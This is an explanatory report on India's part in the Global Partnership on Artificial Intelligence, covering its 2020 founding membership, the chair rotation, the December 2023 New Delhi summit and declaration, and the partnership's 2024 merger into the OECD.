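# India in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence and the 2023 New Delhi summit

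## The partnership, India's entry in 2020 and its election as chair in 2022

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. India was one of the 15 founding members that launched it on 15 June 2020. The other members later elected India to the chair, and ministers met in New Delhi in December 2023. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries and do not include India. As chair, India aimed to give developing countries, often called the Global South, a larger part in the partnership. How far it succeeded depends partly on what kind of body GPAI was and on when India led it. Official accounts give two different dates for when India led it.

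### Origins

The idea came from Canada and France. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* traces it to a joint statement that Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron made in June 2018, shortly before that year's summit of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. They planned an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence". The two governments announced its mandate in December 2018 and published a draft declaration of the values its participants would share in May 2019. These values included human rights, democratic institutions and the bridging of digital divides, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). By August 2019 the G7 leaders were using the name Global Partnership on AI.

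The United States was the last G7 country to agree to join. The Trump administration had objected that too much attention to regulation would slow American innovation, but it changed its position in May 2020 after negotiations narrowed the partnership's scope. "It would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body," Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press (Daily Excelsior, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*). Kratsios also presented the partnership as a democratic answer to China's use of AI, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) drew the same contrast. G7 technology ministers approved the launch on 28 May, which is why some reports date GPAI's start to that month.

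GPAI formally began with the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 15 June 2020. The signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied projects, and they set up four expert working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In the short term, the experts were also to study how AI could help against COVID-19.

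### How the partnership worked before the merger

GPAI could not make rules for its members. Under its governing document, the *Terms of Reference* (2022), as revised by members in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, membership carried no legally binding rights or obligations. Governments were therefore free to ignore its experts' reports. The partnership was to put existing principles into practice rather than write new norms, and its remit excluded national defence. The heaviest sanction was expulsion, which ministers could impose by a two-thirds vote on a country that had failed to act on the shared values.

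The GPAI Council, on which every member had a seat, governed the partnership. It met once a year as the Ministerial Council, where ministers admitted new members, approved the themes for the experts' work and issued declarations. It also met three times a year at working level as the Executive Council, which appointed the experts and approved the work plan and budget. Members voted only when one of them objected, and most decisions then needed a two-thirds majority.

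A smaller Steering Committee, with six government seats and six expert seats, connected the governments with the experts. Three of the government seats went to the countries sharing the chair, two went to other members chosen by the Executive Council, and one was reserved for an emerging or developing country. The reserved seat appears to have been added in the Tokyo revision, since GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) listed only five government seats a year earlier. It therefore predates India's time as chair, as does a line in the revised mission statement that commits GPAI to take "particular account" of the interests and priorities of emerging and developing countries.

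The experts formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group, drawn from science, industry, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. They served three-year terms as individuals, without pay from GPAI. Each GPAI member could nominate up to three experts, and other candidates could put themselves forward. Inma Martinez, who chaired the group, told the UN's Internet Governance Forum that it had so many European experts because so many of the nominating members were European (IGF, 2023). She said bringing in voices from developing countries was a task for the years ahead.

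One of the four working groups proposed each project to the Steering Committee, which combined the proposals into a yearly work plan and sent it to the Executive Council for approval. The experts then carried out the work with administrative help from an Expert Support Centre, and they, not any government, were responsible for the finished report. According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, the Montreal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre, run by the French computer science institute INRIA, supported the other two. GPAI's *Community* page lists a third centre, in Tokyo, which came later.

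The OECD hosted GPAI's Secretariat, which prepared the meetings of the Council and the Steering Committee. The OECD could also attend all GPAI meetings as a permanent observer. But GPAI was separate from the OECD in law and in name, and every GPAI publication had to state that it did not represent the views of the OECD or its members.

Members were to finance the Secretariat through equal voluntary contributions, so Senegal's share was the same as that of the United States unless the Council granted an exception. Alan Paic, the head of the Secretariat, said in the IGF session that France and Canada had historically provided the basic project budget, with other support coming in kind. In Tokyo the ministers had backed a pooled fund to which all members could contribute, but eleven months later Paic said it was still to come. Governments also paid for their own delegates' travel. The terms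 of reference provide for help to emerging and developing members that cannot afford the expense, but do not specify how much or who would pay. Developing countries had the same vote as other members, but the project money and the institutes supporting the work were largely French and Canadian.

### How India came to join

India had expressed interest by May 2019, when Canada and France presented their planned panel at a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The Government of Canada listed India among those interested, alongside Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union.

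Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, visited France on 22 and 23 August 2019, and the two governments adopted a roadmap on cybersecurity and digital technology. In the text, which the Assam newspaper The Sentinel printed as *Indo-French Road map on Cyber security and Digital Technology*, both countries commit to taking part in the International Panel. Modi then went to the G7 summit at Biarritz as Macron's guest. PMINDIA's *India-France Joint Statement on Visit of PM to France* (2019) gives digital transformation as one of the reasons France wanted India there. On 26 August, the leaders of the G7, Australia, Chile, India and South Africa jointly acknowledged the Canadian and French initiative in the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019).

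None of these documents records a formal invitation to become a founding member. The sequence of events suggests that France did most to bring India in, and that India had asked to take part before Biarritz. Attending the summit was not enough to become a founder. Australia, Chile, India and South Africa all endorsed the text as guests, but only Australia and India became founders.

Countries could join GPAI without belonging to the OECD. Among the fourteen founding countries, only India and Singapore were outside it. As a founder, India had a full vote from the start in a partnership whose principles the OECD had already settled. It put its name to the joint statement of June 2020, which ties members to shared democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI", the set of principles for trustworthy AI that the OECD adopted in May 2019. Later applicants could either adhere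 to the Recommendation or endorse the principles in an annex to GPAI's terms of reference. The annex reproduces the Recommendation's principles word for word, so a government could accept their content without signing up to an OECD instrument.

When India joined in 2020, the government mostly emphasised the country's standing and experience. Its release, as the Press Trust of India reported it in The Tribune's *India joins GPAI as founding member to support responsible, human-centric development*, placed India in a league of leading economies and cited its new national AI strategy and AI portal. India would "actively participate in the global development of Artificial Intelligence", drawing on its use of digital technology for inclusive growth. The report does not mention speaking for other developing countries, an argument that came with the bid for the chair. *Global Partnership on Artificial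 Intelligence*, a page from the government's Digital India programme, explains the candidacy by India's position as one of the biggest economies in the Global South and a leader in AI.

### From fifteen members to twenty-nine

According to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*, Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain were due to join GPAI after its Council's first meeting in December 2020, which would bring it to nineteen members.

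The second enlargement came at the Paris summit of 11 November 2021. Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021) counted Israel as the twentieth member and reported that the partnership had accepted four more countries, which would make twenty-four, and turned down another four, at least for the time being. The OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*, in a list that predates the next enlargement, names twenty-five members, six of them new since 2020: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel and Sweden. The list is more reliable, since a reporter at the summit could easily have missed one accession.

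The partnership welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye as members on 22 November 2022, according to its ministers' declaration from Tokyo (GPAI, 2022). This brought the total to twenty-nine members, made up of twenty-eight countries and the European Union. Indian statements from the days around the summit still give the total as twenty-five.

Five of the six countries that joined in 2021 were European Union states, and the first African member, Senegal, joined a year later. The admission rules partly explain this. An applicant had to show an active record on responsible AI, and the members also weighed the level of AI expertise in its region, a test that favours countries with established research. Renaud Vedel, who coordinated France's AI strategy, described GPAI to Al-Monitor in 2021 as a group of countries with advanced AI technologies that shared the OECD's values. The 2022 revision,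 which also came before India took the lead, softened the expertise test by requiring assessors to allow for differences between regions, and required the Executive Council to seek out candidates from under-represented regions.

China was not on any of these lists. Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* noted its absence again in December 2023, when members were talking about admitting more "like-minded" countries.

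### The 2022 election and the dates of India's chairmanship

In 2022 India won election as the partnership's next chair. It received more than two thirds of the first-preference votes, according to India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), whose account appeared in Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022) on the eve of the Tokyo summit. Canada and the United States came next and took the two additional government seats on the Steering Committee. The Tokyo declaration confirms that India won, but the ministry is the source for the margin. India needed only a simple majority, and its larger share of the vote shows that it had support well beyond the few developing countries then in the partnership.

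Indian officials then announced the outcome in a way that has confused later accounts. MeitY said India would take over the chair for 2022–23, in a "symbolic takeover from France". A government release the next day, reproduced by Indian Bureaucracy as *India takes over as Council Chair of Global Partnership on AI*, began by saying that India had "today assumed the Chair". The business press repeated this, as did *Work together on framework to prevent user harm* (Singal, 2022). But a few paragraphs into its statement, MeitY had named Japan as Lead Council Chair, France as Outgoing Chair and India as Incoming Chair.

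The second description is the correct one. Three countries share the leadership of the GPAI Council in staggered one-year terms. A newly elected country spends its first year as Incoming Support Chair, its second as Lead Chair and its third as Outgoing Support Chair. GPAI's records give this rotation:

| Lead Chair's year | Outgoing Support Chair | Lead Chair | Incoming Support Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
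| 2022 | Canada | France | Japan |
| 2023 | France | Japan | India |
| 2024 | Japan | India | Serbia |

At Tokyo, France handed the lead to Japan, and India took the supporting post that Japan had held. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had announced in October, in *Holding GPAI Summit 2022 in Japan* (2022), that Japan would chair the partnership for a year from November. Digital India gives the same order as the table, with India as Lead Chair in 2024.

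The mistake was easy to make for two reasons. First, all three countries hold the title of chair, so a government that has just won the election can loosely say it has become a chair. Second, terms run from one late-autumn summit to the next and so span two calendar years. Yoichi Iida, a senior official at the Japanese ministry, explained in the IGF session that a Lead Chair hosts its summit on the first day of its term, whereas most organisations would hold it at the end. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021) called France the chair for 2021–2022, while the Tokyo declaration lists France as Lead Chair for 2022. Japan's term was 2022–23 and India's was 2023–24 under the Canadian labelling.

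The Lead Chair runs the Council's meetings, hosts the summit and speaks for the members in public. The Incoming Support Chair assists the Lead Chair, and its main power is to propose themes for the experts' work in the following year. India held this lesser role from November 2022 until December 2023, when its year as Lead Chair began at the New Delhi summit.

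## India's programme and the December 2023 summit in New Delhi

India presented its programme in October 2023, two months before it took the lead, at a session on GPAI at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. One purpose of the session, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023), was to discuss how to make the partnership more inclusive and its work more relevant to the Global South. Two MeitY officials spoke for India: Kavita Bhatia, who coordinated the ministry's work on emerging technologies, and Abhishek Singh, who headed IndiaAI.

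### India's requests

Bhatia wanted GPAI to have an "independent identity" and to become the point of contact for information, standards and frameworks on AI, as the World Health Organization (WHO) is for health (transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI*, 2023). The comparison was ambitious because GPAI had 29 members and could bind none of them, whereas the WHO is a United Nations agency to which nearly every country belongs, and its assembly can adopt binding health regulations. Singh chose a more modest model, the Internet Governance Forum itself, which brings governments, companies and civil society together every year but takes no decisions. As a member outside the OECD, India probably had more to gain from GPAI's independence than most members did.

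India also wanted more members, so that the experts would bring a wider range of national and regional views. *India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI* (2023), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, counted only four members from the Global South: Argentina, Brazil, India and Senegal. It found that GPAI had taken no concrete steps to involve more Global South countries since Argentina and Senegal joined. Alan Paic of the Secretariat also included Mexico, Serbia and Türkiye in his list of emerging and developing members, but on either count these countries were a small minority.

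Paic told the session that the 2023 application round had closed and the next would open in 2024, so new applicants could not join in time for the summit. A former adviser to the Peruvian government asked how Peru could become a member. A Slovak official asked whether non-members could come to New Delhi, and Singh replied that they could attend the side events and the exhibition but not the formal meetings.

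The request with the most practical consequences was for computing power. Training and running large AI models takes costly specialised hardware, which many countries lack. Bhatia wanted GPAI to promote access to computing, data, algorithms and software for countries without them. Singh said a few companies and a few nations held much of the technology, and he announced "collaborative AI" as a theme for India's year leading GPAI. He asked whether members could share computing infrastructure and datasets. He credited the idea to Paic, who often spoke of a "CERN for AI". At CERN, a laboratory near Geneva, many countries jointly pay for particle physics research that none could easily afford alone.

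Paic reasoned that large private companies did much of the research, while governments divided their smaller spending among separate national programmes. If governments pooled their data and computing power through GPAI, public researchers might catch up. India had proposed something similar a year earlier. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, its minister of state for electronics and IT, suggested that GPAI build common AI technologies and platforms for all its members, as reported in LatestLY's *India Calls on Global AI Group Members to Come Up with Framework* (2022). But nobody at the Kyoto session estimated the cost or said who would pay. CERN runs on regular contributions from its member states, while GPAI's pooled fund for projects was not yet working.

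India had already shown that it could reach developing countries without GPAI. Singh described a meeting on "digital public infrastructure" (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) that India had hosted in Pune in June 2023, during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Almost 50 countries from outside the G20 came, and eight of them signed agreements directly with India to copy parts of its systems.

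India spent much of its preparatory year organising meetings between GPAI's experts and people working on AI in India. The Observer Research Foundation reported that the first took place on 1 June. By October India had held meetings for three of the four working groups and was planning one on the future of work.

### Three days in New Delhi

The summit ran from 12 to 14 December 2023 at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. The government counted about 30 sessions and more than 22,000 attendees, over 15,000 of them online, in a closing statement reproduced in India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023). Roughly 7,000 people therefore attended in person. The statement does not break the total down by country, so it doesn't show how many participants came from developing countries.

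GPAI's formal meetings took up a small part of the timetable in *Agenda GPAI Summit 2023*, issued by the government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD, 2023). The Executive Council met on the first evening, the ministers on the second afternoon and the Steering Committee on the third, all in closed sessions. India also scheduled 26 side events, and GPAI's experts held nine of their own.

Several sessions addressed India's themes. One was to discuss how governments could pool resources through GPAI and what the large suppliers of computing power could contribute. Another covered farming in the Global South. Neema Lugangira, a Tanzanian member of parliament who chaired a network of African legislators on internet governance, gave a keynote on the global AI divide, although Tanzania did not belong to GPAI. The results are harder to trace because the government's statement combines the session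 on pooling resources with one on large language models. Its summary is mostly about speech recognition for Indian languages and mentions no plan for sharing computing power.

At a "Pitch Fest" on the second day, the experts sought funding for their projects by presenting them to donor organisations. One of the ten pitches was about AI's effects on workers in Latin America.

Narendra Modi opened the summit on the evening of 12 December. The highlights of his speech issued by his office (PMINDIA, 2023) list three of his ideas together: a global framework for ethical AI, a watermark and a colour-coded audit. The full text, *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (PMINDIA, 2023), shows he meant them for different audiences.

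He meant the framework for the whole world. It would include protocols for testing and deploying high-risk or "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems. He wanted countries to complete it within a fixed time but named no date. On the watermark, he asked the assembled experts whether software could mark information or products as AI-generated, so that users would know the limits of such material. On the audit, he asked officials of India's central and state governments whether they could sort AI tools into red, yellow and green according to their capabilities. The audit was therefore an idea for India's own administration, not a proposal to GPAI.

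Modi mentioned the Global South once, saying it would accept AI if it realised that it too had a crucial role in developing the technology. He also warned that unequal access to technology had deepened inequality in the last century. But he discussed computing power only for India, where a planned national AI mission would provide it to start-ups and innovators, and he did not repeat his officials' idea of shared infrastructure. In February 2026 he was still arguing for common rules, this time for a trusted global data framework and transparent "glass box" safety rules, according to PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

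The government's closing statement lists ten major outcomes of the summit, starting with the declaration and then Modi's call for a global framework. Others, such as "India Shines as Global Hub for AI Innovation", are about India's own standing. None of the ten mentions developing countries.

### What the ministers agreed

On 13 December the ministers adopted GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), a text of 14 short paragraphs. Paragraph 6 lists the risks that concerned them: misinformation, unemployment, opaque or unfair systems, weak safeguards for personal data and intellectual property, and dangers to democracy and human rights. It also includes "equitable access to resources", which "must be considered, accounted for, or addressed". The "or" means a government could satisfy this wording just by considering the matter.

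In paragraph 7, the main passage on computing, the ministers support India's "intention", as Lead Chair for 2024, to promote collaboration by backing projects on equitable access to computing, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. Bhatia named nearly the same items in the same order in her October talk, according to the raw captions published by the IGF, so India very probably supplied the wording.

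Bhatia had wanted access for countries that lack these resources, but the ministers wrote of collaboration "among GPAI Members", and most developing countries were not members. The ministers also required projects to comply with intellectual property and data protection laws. They created no fund or shared facility, and no member promised a contribution.

In paragraph 8, the ministers support developing skills, infrastructure, policies and ways of managing risk, "including among low and middle-income countries". They do not specify who would provide the help or how much.

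Paragraph 9 makes sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI's work, a definite but limited result. Japan had added its own theme, "AI for a resilient society", the year before. The paragraph covers food production, soil quality, drought, floods and conditions for agricultural workers, which are pressing matters in countries where many people live by farming. GPAI's experts already had a project on agriculture, led by Inma Martinez, so the new priority had work to build on.

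The last two paragraphs deal with GPAI's position and its membership. Paragraph 13 calls GPAI a "nodal initiative", a phrase that sounds odd outside India. Indian officials commonly use "nodal" for the body that coordinates work on a subject. In the same paragraph, the ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and supported closer work with the G7, G20, OECD and UNESCO. This placed GPAI alongside those bodies without giving it authority over them.

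Paragraph 14 commits the ministers to a more diverse membership but keeps the condition of shared values and sets no target or deadline. Its opening word, "reaffirm", is accurate because the rules revised in Tokyo already called for wider recruitment.

| India's request in October 2023 | Text in the 2023 Declaration |
|---|---|
| A point of contact for AI, like the WHO for health | A "nodal initiative" with "a key role" in global cooperation (paragraph 13) |
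| An independent identity for GPAI | A promise to strengthen its "independent and unique identity" (13) |
| More members, with more varied views | A "particular focus on low and middle-income countries", without a target (14) |
| Computing, data and software for countries without them | Support for India's "intention" to back projects on equitable access (7) |
| Perhaps a shared computing infrastructure | Nothing |
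| Wider use of GPAI's work | A commitment to promote its adoption "wherever feasible" (11) |

Japan brought a more concrete proposal to the same meeting, which was to open a third Expert Support Centre, in Tokyo (ITU Association of Japan, *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center*, 2025). Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official at the Kyoto session, had explained that his government was looking for funding and staff to run it. A support centre is much cheaper than an international computing facility, and Japan did not need other members to pay for it.

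Senegal gained a larger role that day by joining the Steering Committee, according to Rediff. It probably took the seat already reserved for an emerging or developing country.

### The minister's account of the declaration

Most of the public first heard about the declaration from Chandrasekhar, who briefed reporters on 13 December. He said the ministers had talked for four and a half hours, an hour and a half longer than scheduled, and had adopted the text unanimously. According to a Press Trust of India report carried by Rediff, he said the declaration promised joint AI applications in healthcare and agriculture, and that members had also agreed to focus on including countries from the Global South and to make the benefits of AI available to people there. The agency also reported, in its opening sentence, that members had pledged to create "a global governance framework for safe and trusted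 AI".

The declaration supports only part of Chandrasekhar's paraphrase. It never uses the words "Global South", but "low and middle-income countries" refers to much the same countries, so his paraphrase was reasonable on membership. He overstated the benefits, since the ministers had not promised AI platforms or solutions to anyone. The declaration gives agriculture its own paragraph but does not mention healthcare. Chandrasekhar may have been describing what ministers discussed, and the summit did include a session on health, but he presented healthcare as part of what the declaration promised.

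The claim about a global framework is the most misleading. In paragraph 3 the ministers commit themselves to work on regulations, policies and standards "within our respective jurisdictions", which leaves each government to make its own rules. In paragraph 8 they support developing "governance mechanisms" collaboratively but do not commit members to a common set. Modi had called for a global framework with a time limit the day before, but the ministers adopted neither the framework nor the time limit.

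Reporters at first had little chance to check the briefing against the declaration. In *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*, Jain (2023) reported in the Deccan Herald that the text was not yet public. Drawing on the briefing, she wrote that a task force or smaller grouping would draft principles for regulating AI, and that members might then hold a mid-term meeting to discuss them. The declaration provides for neither the group nor the meeting. On 21 December, Rajiv Bhatia, a former Indian ambassador, wrote that the text was still not public. In Gateway House's *New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration* (2023), he called the summit a major step towards sharing AI's benefits fairly, relying on Chandrasekhar for the part about healthcare.

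By then the text was already online. Suchith Anand, an adviser on AI ethics, had sent colleagues a link on 19 December, in a message included in Anand (2024), *Building upon the Global Partnership on AI Ministerial Declaration New Delhi 2023*. But the minister's version had still spread. CyberPeace's *Unanimous Adoption of New Delhi Declaration on AI* describes joint work on medical treatment and attention to the needs of the Global South as commitments in the declaration itself.

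### A different emphasis from Bletchley

Six weeks earlier, India had signed another declaration on AI, at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) focuses on frontier AI. Its signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of human control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these dangers and to develop safety testing.

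None of that language is in the New Delhi text. The GPAI ministers noted the rapid improvement of advanced AI systems, but the risks they listed were familiar and mostly social and economic. The New Delhi text goes further on access. The Bletchley signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and mentioned the digital divide, but they did not address who has computing power and data. India could sign both texts without contradiction, and Modi's speech in New Delhi drew on both sets of concerns.

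Bletchley also drew a wider range of countries. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia, the Philippines and China all signed its declaration, and none of them belonged to GPAI. India hoped to give developing countries a larger role through GPAI, but Senegal was the partnership's only African member. More African governments took part in Bletchley, although that meeting was about the dangers of the most advanced AI.

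### How much the wording was worth

The first argument for the declaration is that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union all accepted that access to computing and data belongs in the governance of AI, alongside risks such as misinformation and threats to human rights. They could have treated access as a matter for aid budgets or the market. GPAI's ministers could produce little more than an agreed text in an afternoon, and much of this one followed India's wording.

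Members kept some of that wording in their next declaration, in July 2024, recalling the "nodal initiative" and repeating the commitment on membership (GPAI, 2024). Equitable access was again a theme when India hosted a much larger AI summit in February 2026, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) by the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries.

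The opposing case is that the members with resources gave nothing away. Paragraph 7 gave researchers in Dakar no computing time, and paragraph 14 gave applicants no right to join. The text had no budget, pilot project or date for reporting back, though a non-binding text can include all of these. It also left out the shared facility, the boldest idea from October.

The second case is stronger if judged by what developing countries received. India had influenced what the members would put in writing, which was a diplomatic achievement, but it had not persuaded them to share anything. In paragraph 7 they endorsed India's own plan, which left India to find the projects and the money for them during its year as Lead Chair.

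## The 2024 merger with the OECD

When India became Lead Chair in December 2023, GPAI's members did not know who would run their Secretariat after June 2024. The OECD hosted it under an agreement with Canada and France that ended in December 2023. Members had failed to negotiate a successor agreement during 2023, so they supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024. This account comes from the merger's concept note, GPAI(2024)5/REV2, which the Secretariat drafted and GPAI (2024) issued on 26 June. The note gives no reason for the failure to reach an agreement.

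Funding was a long-standing weakness of GPAI. *A new institution for governing AI*, a 2024 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, says GPAI attracted members by leading them to expect small, voluntary or in-kind contributions. Governments also found it nearly impossible to pay into the Montreal and Paris institutes, which belonged to other governments. Staff left often, and the early momentum faded. The commentary estimates that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI's members were contributing EUR 54,000 each to the Secretariat, so full payment by all 29 would have raised less than EUR 1.6 million.

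### From two options to one

At the December 2023 summit, India, by then the Chair, proposed a small working group on GPAI's future, and the Executive Council and the ministers welcomed the idea. Eighteen members joined at first. The group met five times between January and May 2024 and had to discuss questions as basic as what members wanted GPAI to be and what it should produce.

On 7 March the group put two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council chose the joint body that day. It asked the group to work out the details while keeping GPAI's identity and brand, including more countries, serving the members and involving the experts.

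The extension had less than four months left. A Secretariat outside the OECD would have needed a host, staff and a budget by then, and the GPAI concept note contains no estimate of the cost. The deadline probably made even members who valued independence more likely to choose the OECD.

The Executive Council approved a draft on 4 June, on condition that it clarify the role of the Expert Support Centres. One member, which the note does not name, then asked for clearer wording on members' equal footing and on oversight of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement expired, to approve it in writing. Silence counted as consent. Ministers later annexed this version to their declaration, so the structure was already formally in place when they met in New Delhi on 3 July.

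### The terms

The integrated partnership included all GPAI and OECD members, comprising 44 countries and the European Union. Its ministers meet as the Council, normally once a year, to set the general direction and adopt a declaration. All members meet at least twice a year in the Plenary, the main working body, which approves the work programme and budget, admits new members and clears reports for publication. A smaller Steering Group meets about once a month to prepare proposals but cannot make decisions.

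| | GPAI before July 2024 | Integrated partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Hosted by the OECD for a legally separate body | Part of the OECD, under its procedural and financial rules |
| Decisions | Usually a two-thirds vote if a member objected | Consensus |
| Yearly payment | EUR 54,000 from each member, voluntary | EUR 20,000 from members outside the OECD; the others pay through the OECD's core budget |
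| Steering body | One of six government seats reserved for an emerging or developing country | No reserved seat |
| Experts | Three-year terms | No time limit |
| Reports | The experts' own responsibility | Plenary approval for anything under the GPAI name |

The central promise to countries outside the OECD is "equal footing", which the GPAI concept note defines as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership. The rule covers the work programme, the admission of members and observers, and all other decisions. It also covers staffing, and the note describes arrangements, then in progress, to let nationals of every member compete for Secretariat posts on merit.

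Decisions are made by consensus, so any member, whether India or Senegal, can block one. The rule also makes it easier to keep newcomers out, because one government can now block an applicant that all the others want. Applicants must also adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, as OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* confirms. They can no longer endorse the principles in GPAI's own annex instead.

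The fee is lower than the old contribution, but members have less choice about paying it. The change saved Senegal EUR 34,000 a year if it had been paying its full share. The country chairing the Council still pays for the Council's meeting, which may discourage poorer members from taking the post. Canada, France and Japan still fund their own support centres.

The partnership also merged GPAI's Multistakeholder Expert Group with ONE AI, the OECD's network of experts. Members nominate people to the combined group, and the Secretariat can invite others to improve the balance of regions, disciplines and gender. The Secretariat could use these invitations to correct the overrepresentation of Europe in the old group.

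The experts lost some control over their work. The Secretariat now prepares the outline of each report in the official programme with them, then writes the report in consultation with them. The Steering Group and the Plenary comment along the way, and the Plenary must approve the final report. Experts and support centres can still run projects outside the programme under a separate "affiliated" brand, but members get three weeks to comment on each proposal, and the partnership's budget does not fund these projects.

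Brookings traces this change to a misunderstanding dating from GPAI's launch. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The merger gave the experts direct access to the officials who write OECD policy, but it also required those officials to approve what the experts publish.

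### The July meeting in New Delhi

India had offered to host an extra ministerial meeting in July, and it took place on the 3rd at the Bharat Mandapam, with some ministers joining online. Jitin Prasada, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, chaired the meeting, according to the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024). Hiroshi Yoshida represented Japan, the outgoing chair, and Jelena Begović represented Serbia, the incoming chair. Officials from the OECD and UNESCO also attended.

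The 2024 Declaration (GPAI, 2024) announced the merger and invited countries outside both organisations to join. It named "widening digital divides between and within countries" among the risks of AI and gave the partnership a role in closing them. Although India was halfway through its year as Lead Chair, the declaration did not repeat the ministers' December 2023 support for projects on equitable access to computing power and datasets, which had been India's most practical request.

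The subject came up instead at the Global IndiaAI Summit, which MeitY held at the same venue on 3 and 4 July. According to MeitY's report on GPAI's website, 2,000 people attended in person and more than 10,000 online, both well below December's figures. Much of the programme concerned the IndiaAI Mission, a USD 1.25 billion national scheme that the government had approved in March, and half of the twelve session titles begin with "IndiaAI".

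Two other sessions were closer to India's aims in GPAI. One, on "collaborative AI", brought members, experts and companies together to look for ways to overcome the global AI divide. The other was a roundtable on empowering the Global South. In a session on health, Kartik Adapa, a regional adviser at the World Health Organization, called for organisations such as the OECD and the UN to include Global South countries fairly in their working groups and advisory bodies.

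MeitY's list of outcomes includes the merger and Global South countries' thanks to India for helping to give them a voice, but no agreed way of sharing computing power.

### How India presented the merger

The concept note does not record which of the two options India or any other member preferred. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024), published on the day ministers met, comes closest to giving an Indian position. Citing government insiders, it presents the enlargement as India's proposal. According to the article, MeitY had spent six months negotiating to bring OECD countries into GPAI and to give the Global South a larger part in regulating AI, and the partnership would grow to nearly 44 countries and then to 65 by February, reducing the dominance of European Union states.

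This shows how Indian officials wanted people to see the merger once members had agreed to it. It is weak evidence of what India argued in the working group in January or at the Executive Council in March. Nothing in the terms allows GPAI to regulate anyone, although the headline described it as a future world regulator of AI.

The Indian account described the merger as OECD countries joining GPAI. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote instead that members supported a move to "integrate GPAI into the OECD structure". The Australian description fits the terms better, because GPAI supplied the name, its support centres and part of the expert community, while the OECD supplied the staff, the rules and most of the money.

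### Independence against security

In December 2023, ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity", but seven months later they merged it with the OECD. The wording of the 2024 Declaration suggests some awareness of the conflict between these decisions. In paragraph 6, three paragraphs before announcing the merger, the ministers "recognise" the earlier declaration, in which they "stated" their dedication to an independent GPAI. They "reaffirm" only its commitment to a more diverse membership.

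The independence that GPAI's members gave up in the merger had always been limited, since the OECD already hosted the Secretariat. According to Brookings, members other than Canada and France felt little ownership of GPAI because they thought those two countries controlled it. India had much less to lose than it would have had in a body with its own staff and income.

Governments had come to use the OECD to work out shared definitions of AI, ways of classifying AI systems and methods of tracking AI incidents. The merger let India help direct and approve this kind of work as an equal member of GPAI, without joining the OECD, which an independent GPAI could not have offered. Brookings, which strongly favours the merger, expected GPAI's findings to feed directly into OECD recommendations. One secretariat would also do the work of two, and salaries would no longer depend on voluntary payments.

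Countries outside the OECD have also co-chaired the partnership on an equal footing. Serbia did so in 2025, and Singapore did so at the Council's meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. Ministers at that meeting praised the merger's success (GPAI, 2026), although governments seldom criticise their own initiatives in joint statements.

The bargain's weakness is that the six members outside the OECD have limited control over the partnership's funding. All members approve the partnership's budget together, but it then becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, which OECD members adopt. At a fee of EUR 20,000 each, those six would contribute EUR 120,000 a year in total. They have an equal voice in planning the spending, but they could not keep the partnership going if OECD governments decided to cut it.

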